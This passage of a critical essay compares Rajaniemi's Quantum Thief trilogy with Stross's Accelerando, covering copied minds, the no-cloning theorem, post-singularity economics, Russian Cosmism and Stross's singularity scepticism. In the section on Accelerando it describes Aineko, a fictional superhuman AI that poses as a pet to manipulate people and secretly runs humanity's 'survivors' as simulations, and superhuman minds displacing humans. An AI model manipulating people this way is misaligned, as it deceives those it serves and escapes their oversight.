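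A shared desire seems a much better test of loyalty than of survival. If an enemy destroyed every copy of Chen, it would be little comfort to him that a stranger also hated death. *The Fractal Prince* has a harder case, in which Chen is searching for an upload of himself as a small child. He needs the boy because the boy hasn't yet become like him, so by the Founders' own test the boy isn'tChen, even though he has Chen's name and early memories.

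The zoku rely on physics to establish identity, since two people can't both hold a quantum state that nobody can copy. Gwern thinks the drawback is that the jewels slowly brainwash their owners into serving the zoku. Orion's Arm is more cheerful, and says that zoku members alter their minds and identities to suit the situation or on a whim. Both may be right. If a quantum state establishes who you are, you can change your personality as often as you like and still be identified, and the zoku only has to make sure you stay loyal.

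But this doesn't settle whether a gogol of a zoku member would be the same person. It would have all her memories and insist that it was her, but as Egan points out about Durham's Copy, any accurate copy would say the same. If a person is a pattern of memories and thoughts, the gogol has as good a claim to be her as she does. The zoku have to believe that the quantum state is part of her and not just a very secure way to identify her, and they can't use physics to find out whether that is true.

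### What a thief can steal

The no-cloning theorem follows from one basic property of quantum mechanics. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a mixture of the two called a superposition, *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where *a* and *b* determine the chances of finding 0 or 1. Suppose a machine can copy the simple states, so that it turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat each part of a superposition as it would treat that part alone. Its output is therefore different from two real copies:

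Machine's output: *a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩

Two real copies: *a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩

They agree only if *a* or *b* is zero, in which case there was no superposition to begin with. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the machine's two bits always match when someone measures them, but real copies would match only half the time. The attempt also spoils the original, which is now entangled with the second bit and no longer has a state of its own.

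The machine can copy plain 0s and 1s, which are all a gogol consists of. The theorem also doesn't protect a known state, because anyone who knows *a* and *b* can prepare as many examples as they like. A quantum state can therefore be valuable only if nobody knows how to prepare it.

Rajaniemi told Locus that this is the reason for the title of the first book. He had wondered what a gentleman thief would steal in a society with plenty of everything, and then realised that quantum information can't be copied and so might be scarce enough to be valuable. The zoku came from the same thought, with shared entanglement as their scarce resource. The idea suits a story about Lupin because stealing a quantum state deprives the owner of it, which copying an ordinary file usually doesn't. Rajaniemi's account is fairly strong evidence that this part of the trilogy came from his own knowledge of physics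 rather than from Egan.

### Does Rajaniemi mean the physics?

In the comment where he praised Rajaniemi's "hard physics", Stross also linked to a review by the critic John Clute and called it the nearest thing to a rave he had ever seen from Clute. Clute loved *The Quantum Thief* but disagreed with Stross about the physics. Reviewing an uncorrected proof for Strange Horizons (2010), he noticed an occasional "whiff of doubletalk physics" and said that Rajaniemi "never means a word of it, as physics". He thought that if the term hard science fiction means anything, it should involve "the testing of propositions", but he found that in this novel a thing becomes true as soon as it has a name. He made an exception for gevulot, which he thought might have a real future.

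Gwern takes nearly the opposite view, that most technical details sound like nonsense but are real. Gwern doesn't mention Clute and is answering readers who accuse Rajaniemi of using entanglement to send messages faster than light, which would be bad physics. According to Gwern, nobody in the trilogy does this, and the zoku use entanglement only to coordinate, for example in secret auctions.

A well-known game shows that this sort of coordination is possible. A referee sends each of two separated players a 0 or a 1 at random, and each must reply with a 0 or a 1 without hearing from the other. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case they win if their replies differ. Without entanglement, they can win at most 75 percent of the time, which they can do by always replying 0. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85 percent of the time. Each player's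 replies still look random whatever the other does, so neither can use them to send a message.

In *The Fractal Prince*, the Sobornost fleet attacks from behind a cosmic string, a hypothetical thread of extremely concentrated energy, and the ships "surf the deficit angle". Goldschlager wanted the book to explain that phrase instead of Schrödinger's cat. The Strange Horizons review complained that the book's jargon buries important plot information.

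The deficit angle comes from general relativity, which predicts that a straight cosmic string removes a thin wedge from the space around it. Light from an object behind the string can then arrive by two routes, so an observer sees the object twice, as the zoku do in the scene. Rajaniemi makes the string ten kilometres long and heavier than the Earth, or at least 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms per metre, which is close to what physicists have calculated for strings from the very early universe. But he also makes it a loop, and by the standard estimate an ordinary loop of that size would radiate away all its energy as gravitational waves in a second or two. In the novel it has lasted since the destruction of Jupiter, because Rajaniemi wanted a cosmic string in the battle.

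Gwern's defence shows that a reader shouldn't assume the physics is fake, although it would be stronger if it quoted the passages about entanglement. It doesn't show that the novels test anything. Clute was wrong to say that Rajaniemi doesn't mean a word of it, since the no-cloning theorem determines what the thief steals and is the reason the two great powers can't live together. But Clute had only the first volume, and Rajaniemi didn't explain the title to Locus until four years later. Clute may also have softened his view. The SF Encyclopedia entry on Rajaniemi, which carries Clute's initials and covers the whole trilogy, lists hard science fiction among the trilogy's ingredients and credits the trilogy with "exuberant rigorousness".

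Gwern thinks Rajaniemi brought some of the suspicion on himself by explaining so little. Readers of Egan's Orthogonal novels, set in a universe with different physics, have no such doubts because Egan explains the physics at length in them and covers the mathematics on his website. Burnham quotes Egan saying that for *Incandescence* he usually had at least three ways to check a result that wasn't in the textbooks.

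But *Permutation City* shows that explanations can also expose mistakes. Durham wants proof that he isn't deluded, so he starts a simulated universe in a state that no earlier state could have produced. He reasons that if he later finds himself inside it and can trace its history back to that state, he will know it could have had no other history. In 2009 the mathematician Yair Glasner wrote to Egan that, by a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, a simulation of this type has such starting states only if some of its states have more than one possible past. Durham therefore can't be sure of tracing the history back, and Egan added the correction to his page.

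Rajaniemi doesn't ask readers to judge him by this standard. He told Geek Chocolate that he didn't really want to call himself a hard science fiction writer and placed himself nearer to the new space opera. He told the World SF Blog in 2011 that the more important result of his scientific background was "a degree of speculative rigour", by which he meant trying hard to work out the consequences of his assumptions. That describes his use of the no-cloning theorem well, but it doesn't fit the Kaminari jewel, which can rewrite the laws of physics. Rajaniemi never explains how the jewel works in enough detail for anyone to find a mistake, whereas Glasner could correct Durham's argument because Egan had written it down.

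## Economy, ideology and plot: Rajaniemi and Charles Stross

Stross is the only one of the three older writers known to have worked with Rajaniemi, in the Edinburgh workshop Writers' Bloc. He also gave *The Quantum Thief* its best-known endorsement, which Jarrold (2010) reprinted in *Reviews for THE QUANTUM THIEF by Hannu Rajaniemi* five weeks before publication. Stross wrote that readers could get a rough idea of Rajaniemi's talent by imagining a Finnish version of Alastair Reynolds, a British writer of space opera, with Greg Egan's "hard physics chops" and the prose of Ted Chiang, an American admired for his short stories. He conceded that Rajaniemi was "better at this stuff than I am".

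Jarrold was Rajaniemi's agent, so he was no more neutral than Stross. Stross compared Rajaniemi with three other writers and didn't claim that Rajaniemi had learned from him. But by saying "this stuff", Stross implied that the two were doing the same kind of work, and several critics agreed.

Jarrold also quotes the British critic and novelist Adam Roberts, who estimated the mix at about 60 percent Stross and 40 percent *Dancers at the End of Time*, Michael Moorcock's 1970s series about idle immortals who can make anything they want. Roberts attributed the inventiveness to the Stross share and the style to the Moorcock share. In his 2012 review of *The Fractal Prince*, Wolfe referred to Rajaniemi's "radically post-Strossian future" but did not say exactly what he meant. Gwern summed up the trilogy as "Accelerando meets Lupin" after a first reading that left Gwern confused. In the full review,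 written after a second reading, Gwern wrote very little about Stross outside a footnote.

These opinions weren't all independent of the endorsement, since some readers had Stross in mind before they started the book. Christian Sauvé writes in *The Quantum Thief, Hannu Rajaniemi* that Stross was talking about the novel months before it came out. Sauvé quotes the cover blurb and then says the book reminds him of Stross's debut, *Singularity Sky* (2003).

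### *Accelerando*

*Accelerando* (2005) consists of nine linked stories that first appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between 2001 and 2004. Three follow Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas and is supported by the grateful people he makes rich. Three follow his daughter Amber, who sets up a small kingdom near Jupiter and sends a copy of herself to another star in a ship the size of a drinks can. The last three are largely about her son Sirhan. Meanwhile, machines take apart the inner planets to make computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Stross, Charles* calls the book the fullest attempt yet to show what a singularity would do to human life.

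Stross based the pace on his own job. He told AFP that he was trying to "bottle up all the future shock" of programming for a dot-com startup that was growing exponentially. In a 2005 interview, Nekoplz's *From Dungeons to Singularity*, he recalled colleagues joking that each calendar year contained five "web years". After writing the first story, he began wondering what life would feel like if the rate of change itself became exponential.

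The novel gives figures for this, many of them in the news bulletins collected in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By the fourth chapter, the processors around people have ten thousand times the combined power of all human brains, and their number doubles every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months. At that rate, their number would grow roughly 56,000-fold in a decade. The human population hardly grows, so people can end up doing almost none of the solar system's thinking without becoming any less clever.

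This is Vinge's problem again, and Stross found it very hard to write about. He told Nekoplz that the singularity had scared writers off because it destroys traditional plots, since human thoughts would matter to events about as much as barking dogs matter to air traffic control. He had so much trouble with the sixth story, "Nightfall", that he wrote a 600-page fantasy novel partway through it for light relief.

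Part of Stross's solution was to make Manfred's robotic cat, Aineko, the narrator, as he explained in a comment on the LessWrong post. Aineko is a superhuman AI that looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate, and the "survivors" in the final chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons. The poster had missed or forgotten this, so it isn't obvious on the page. But it explains how a novel about incomprehensible minds can stay comprehensible, since one of those minds narrates it. Rajaniemi doesn't need such a narrator, because his factions avoid making dragons and his gods are copied people.

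### During the change and centuries after it

Stross shows the singularity as it happens. His bulletins mark the passing decades, and the early ones describe a familiar world where the European Union is still harmonising the curvature of bananas. By the time he reaches a society readers wouldn't recognise, they have seen most of the steps that led to it.

Rajaniemi leaves out the steps that led to his future society. His story starts centuries later, among people who grew up with gogols and exomemory and have no reason to explain them to each other. This makes his books harder to get into, but it lets him write about a society that has had time to settle. The Oubliette has manners, fashions and a false official history, none of which would have time to develop in *Accelerando*, where the economy changes again within a chapter or two.

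The two books share one plot device, a protagonist who has lost his memory. In Stross's third story, "Tourist" (2002), a mugger in Edinburgh steals the equipment that holds much of Manfred's memory, and Manfred has to work out who he is and why he came. Le Flambeur also arrives in a city without his memories and follows clues to them. "Tourist" came out in the year Rajaniemi started at Writers' Bloc and is set in the city where he and Stross met. The similarity is still weak evidence of influence, because amnesia is one of the most common devices in fiction and the parallel comes from the novels rather than from anything either man has said. The novels also use amnesia differently. Manfred's loss shows how much of himself he has already handed over to his gadgets, whereas le Flambeur hid his memories on purpose and may not want to be the man who owned them.

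### Too slow to hire, too useful to free

In the later chapters of *Accelerando*, Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism. It allocates resources far more efficiently, but nobody can really take part without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Many who refuse the surgery end up in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere, where food, air and housing are free. They are richer than any society in our history, but a leaflet for new arrivals calls their home "a poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. Those neighbours, superhuman minds that the refugees call the Vile Offspring, want to turn Earth into more computronium.

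By the principle of comparative advantage, people could still find work alongside the Vile Offspring, but they might not earn enough to live on. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of typing costs her an hour of legal fees. The Vile Offspring could similarly gain by leaving some tasks to humans. But suppose a person's work is worth three units a day, and the matter and energy that keep the person alive would be worth ten as computronium. The machines could then outbid the person for that matter and energy. Posting on Hacker News as cstross, Stross wrote that humanity is extinct by the end of the book, apart from simulations and memories.

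Rajaniemi's solar system also has enormous computing power, but there it makes human minds more valuable, because the factions won't build dragons and copied people are the best components available. His people lose their freedom because the powerful want to use them, whereas Stross's are displaced because the powerful don't need them. This may be the deepest difference between the two futures, although critics who compare the writers don't discuss it.

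Ownership also appears in Stross. He told Nekoplz that his corporations are life forms, which in extreme cases use other thinking beings as "living currency". In "Nightfall", scavengers try to spend Amber's crew. His first story is about uploaded lobsters that want to escape human interference. Manfred finds them jobs on a space project, and the case helps to establish rights for uploads, whereas no such precedent protects Rajaniemi's gogols.

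The Oubliette has a third arrangement, in which Time is both money and permission to go on living in a human body. Each citizen carries a Watch that shows how much Time they have left. Their Time runs down at one second per second even if they buy nothing, so somebody who works eight hours a day has to earn three hours of Time for every hour of work to break even. Anything they buy brings their turn among the Quiet closer. The rich can put off that turn for much longer than the poor.

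This is much gentler than being a gogol, because it is temporary. It also provides workers to maintain the walking city, a job few people would volunteer to do as mute machines. People on Stross's Saturn can stay human for free, but they have no influence over what happens next. Staying human in the Oubliette is expensive, and the city couldn't run without the people who fail to pay. The system might be fair if the citizens had chosen it, but the cryptarchs have edited their memories of how it began. "Oubliette" is French for a dungeon, and Sales (2011), in *The Quantum Thief, Hannu Rajaniemi*, advises readers to take the name as a clue.

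### The heist and the episodes

Stross told Nekoplz that he couldn't say whether *Accelerando*, which consists of nine stories, "works well as a book", although the stories had received nine or ten award nominations. The family and the acceleration connect the episodes, but each has its own problem to solve. Rajaniemi built his first book around what the thief hid on Mars and whether he can get it back, a question that stays open until the end.

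Wolfe thought the detective plot steadied *The Quantum Thief*. He found the strategy "powerfully seductive – if not entirely new", and missed it in *The Fractal Prince*, which draws on the *Arabian Nights*, a less helpful guide for readers than a mystery. The closest the second book comes to a detective plot is when Tawaddud, a rebellious young woman from Sirr, investigates the deaths of three council members. Elsewhere, Wolfe complained, readers get their bearings in one story only to be "whiplashed off" to another. Its tales within tales make *The Fractal Prince* closer in structure to *Accelerando* than *The Quantum Thief* is.

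Sauvé found the familiar heist plot comforting after all the new vocabulary. Sales also found the plot familiar, but was less impressed. He thought the first book was polished and good, but "quite a traditional sf novel" with a modern surface, and often like the novelisation of an anime film. He was partly reacting to the publicity, since Rajaniemi's publisher had confidently predicted that the book would be shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, and it wasn't. The outline of the plot is traditional, as Sales says, but the solution is less so, because the thief discovers that the city's secret ruler is another copy of himself, which couldn't happen in Leblanc's Lupin stories.

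The clearest disagreement with Stross's endorsement comes from Susan Stepney, a computer scientist at the University of York, who quotes his line about Rajaniemi being better and answers "I disagree" (*Books : reviews*, 2011). She thought Rajaniemi had Stross's gift for making a post-singularity world believable, but not his wit, and she never cared enough about the characters. When she reviewed *The Fractal Prince* in 2014, the ship was the only character she was rooting for.

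The leaflet on Saturn shows what she missed. It lists monster trucks among the free necessities of life and tells readers who suspect that they themselves are fictional to contact the city immediately. Stross makes fun of the future itself, whereas Rajaniemi leaves most of the jokes to le Flambeur, who has to maintain a reputation for charm. Gwern counts "too many witty quips" among the burdens the thief wants to escape, which is a good defence of the character but doesn't make the books funnier.

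### The Great Common Task

The only documented exchange of ideas between Rajaniemi and Stross concerns Russian Cosmism. Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903) was a librarian and Orthodox thinker who, according to The Conversation, wanted humanity to use science to revive its ancestors, achieve immortality and regulate the cosmos. Stross summarised the reasoning in a blog post that Boing Boing (2011) quotes. Death would be everyone's common enemy, and defeating it would mean reviving everyone who had ever died. Since they wouldn't all fit on Earth, humanity would have to settle the oceans and space.

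The Sobornost takes its creed from Fyodorov's teaching, and its name is a Russian religious term for a spiritual community. The Founders have kept much less of his ideal of brotherhood, since they fight one another and put the people they save to work. Fyodorov also taught that sons have a duty to resurrect their fathers. Matjek Chen resolved to defeat death after watching his father's assassination. The parallel is close enough that Rajaniemi may have intended it, but he has not confirmed this.

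Rajaniemi told Gwern that he discovered Cosmism in blog posts of the mid-2000s, such as one by the writer Nader Elhefnawy that cited an essay by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. He also mentioned John Gray's *The Immortalization Commission*, but that came out in 2011, too late to have influenced *The Quantum Thief*, his first novel. He remembered talking to Stross about Cosmism and the novel, but Gwern doesn't report who raised the subject. Stross's post appeared in the summer of 2011, months after the novel, so Stross could have got the idea from Rajaniemi.

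Stross had already written about resurrection by computer in *Accelerando*, where the Reformed Tiplerite Church of Latter-Day Saints wants to emulate every possible human being so that all of them can be saved. The church is a joke about Frank Tipler, an American physicist who argued that computers at the end of the universe would bring back the dead. The Vile Offspring do rebuild historical people from records and then dump them on Saturn. These people are given a leaflet saying that their memories of dying are fabricated, that they have never been alive before and that they have no moral right to their old identities. The Sobornost would never accept these claims, because its project assumes that a copy can be the person it was made from. However, it starts from scanned minds, which are much better evidence of what somebody was like than documents are.

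Stross, unlike Rajaniemi, claimed that Fyodorov influenced the Extropians, the Californian transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s. LessWrong's *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* quotes him calling Fyodorov "one of the taproots of Extropian thought". Gwern replies that almost nobody in the West could have read Fyodorov in time. His major work was not translated until 1990, and Gwern finds no trace of him in earlier Western writers on the subject, such as J. D. Bernal and Robert Ettinger, who invented cryonics. A Berdyaev essay that mentions Fyodorov came up on the Extropians' mailing list, but only in the early 2000s. On this view, Stross assumed that one set of ideas had caused another because it was similar and came first. The New Atlantis was also wary of claiming any influence, although it found the similarities interesting.

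Stross later proposed a different route in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, writing that Cosmism is pervasive in science fiction and that Silicon Valley absorbed it from there. This is more plausible, because people can pick up an idea from novels without knowing where the novelists got it. But he doesn't trace Cosmism from one writer to the next, and people have wished for space travel and immortality for so long that several could have combined them independently.

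Several readers on LessWrong objected that the ancestry wouldn't matter even if Stross had it right. One asked whether all geometers should give up meat because Pythagoras was a vegetarian. This objection doesn't apply to Rajaniemi, who doesn't use Cosmism to discredit anyone. Gwern says that he doesn't endorse Stross's history and that Cosmism gives the Sobornost a morality unlike the familiar Western one. This lets the trilogy show what might happen if people who sincerely wanted to save everyone also owned them.

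### Stross's doubts about the singularity

Stross had more or less finished with the singularity before *The Quantum Thief* appeared. In 2005 he told Nekoplz that *Accelerando* was almost certainly the only book he would write about Vinge's kind of singularity. Canavan's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008) quotes an interview in which Stross complained that other writers were using the idea as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything. He did return to it with Cory Doctorow in a 2012 novel, also called *The Rapture of the Nerds*, but that was a comedy about people who take the idea too seriously.

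*Three arguments against the singularity*, a June 2011 blog essay that survives in full on CodeProject, is Stross's fullest argument on the subject. He wrote it because readers of *Accelerando* kept assuming that he believed in what it described. He couldn't prove that superhuman AI was impossible, but he thought it unlikely because it would have to develop from human-equivalent AI, which few people would want. He argued that customers want a machine that understands instructions, not one that gets bored, argues about the destination or has motives of its own, and that the law might restrict research that could create a conscious being. A commenter replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a human-equivalent AI tomorrow.

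This argument doesn't apply to Rajaniemi's future, where nobody had to design a machine with human motives because scanning a person copies the motives too. Stross was more open to uploading, which he called "not obviously impossible", but he expected the body to be the hardest part because human minds evolved to run bodies in physical surroundings. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared an upload among purpose-built AIs to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. In Moravec's account, competition would push uploads to strip away whatever slowed them down. *Accelerando* turns out roughly this way, while Rajaniemi's factions have good reason to stop before the stripping produces a dragon.

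In SFBook's *Interview with Charles Stross & Cory Doctorow*, Stross answered "Probably not" when asked whether the singularity would happen this century. He called the idea an error with roots in Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and has since described the whole outlook as a re-implementation of Christianity. Gwern's objection about translations doesn't apply to this broader claim, since Western technologists could have absorbed Christian ideas without hearing of Fyodorov. But the claim is still about why people believe in the singularity, and they could be right even if they believe in it for bad reasons.

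In the 2011 essay, Stross also predicted that uploading would bring "a holy war to end holy wars", because it would force people to decide whether the soul goes into the machine. Rajaniemi had already published fiction with a similar conflict, in which the Sobornost and the zoku, who have fought one war, disagree about whether a copied person has survived.
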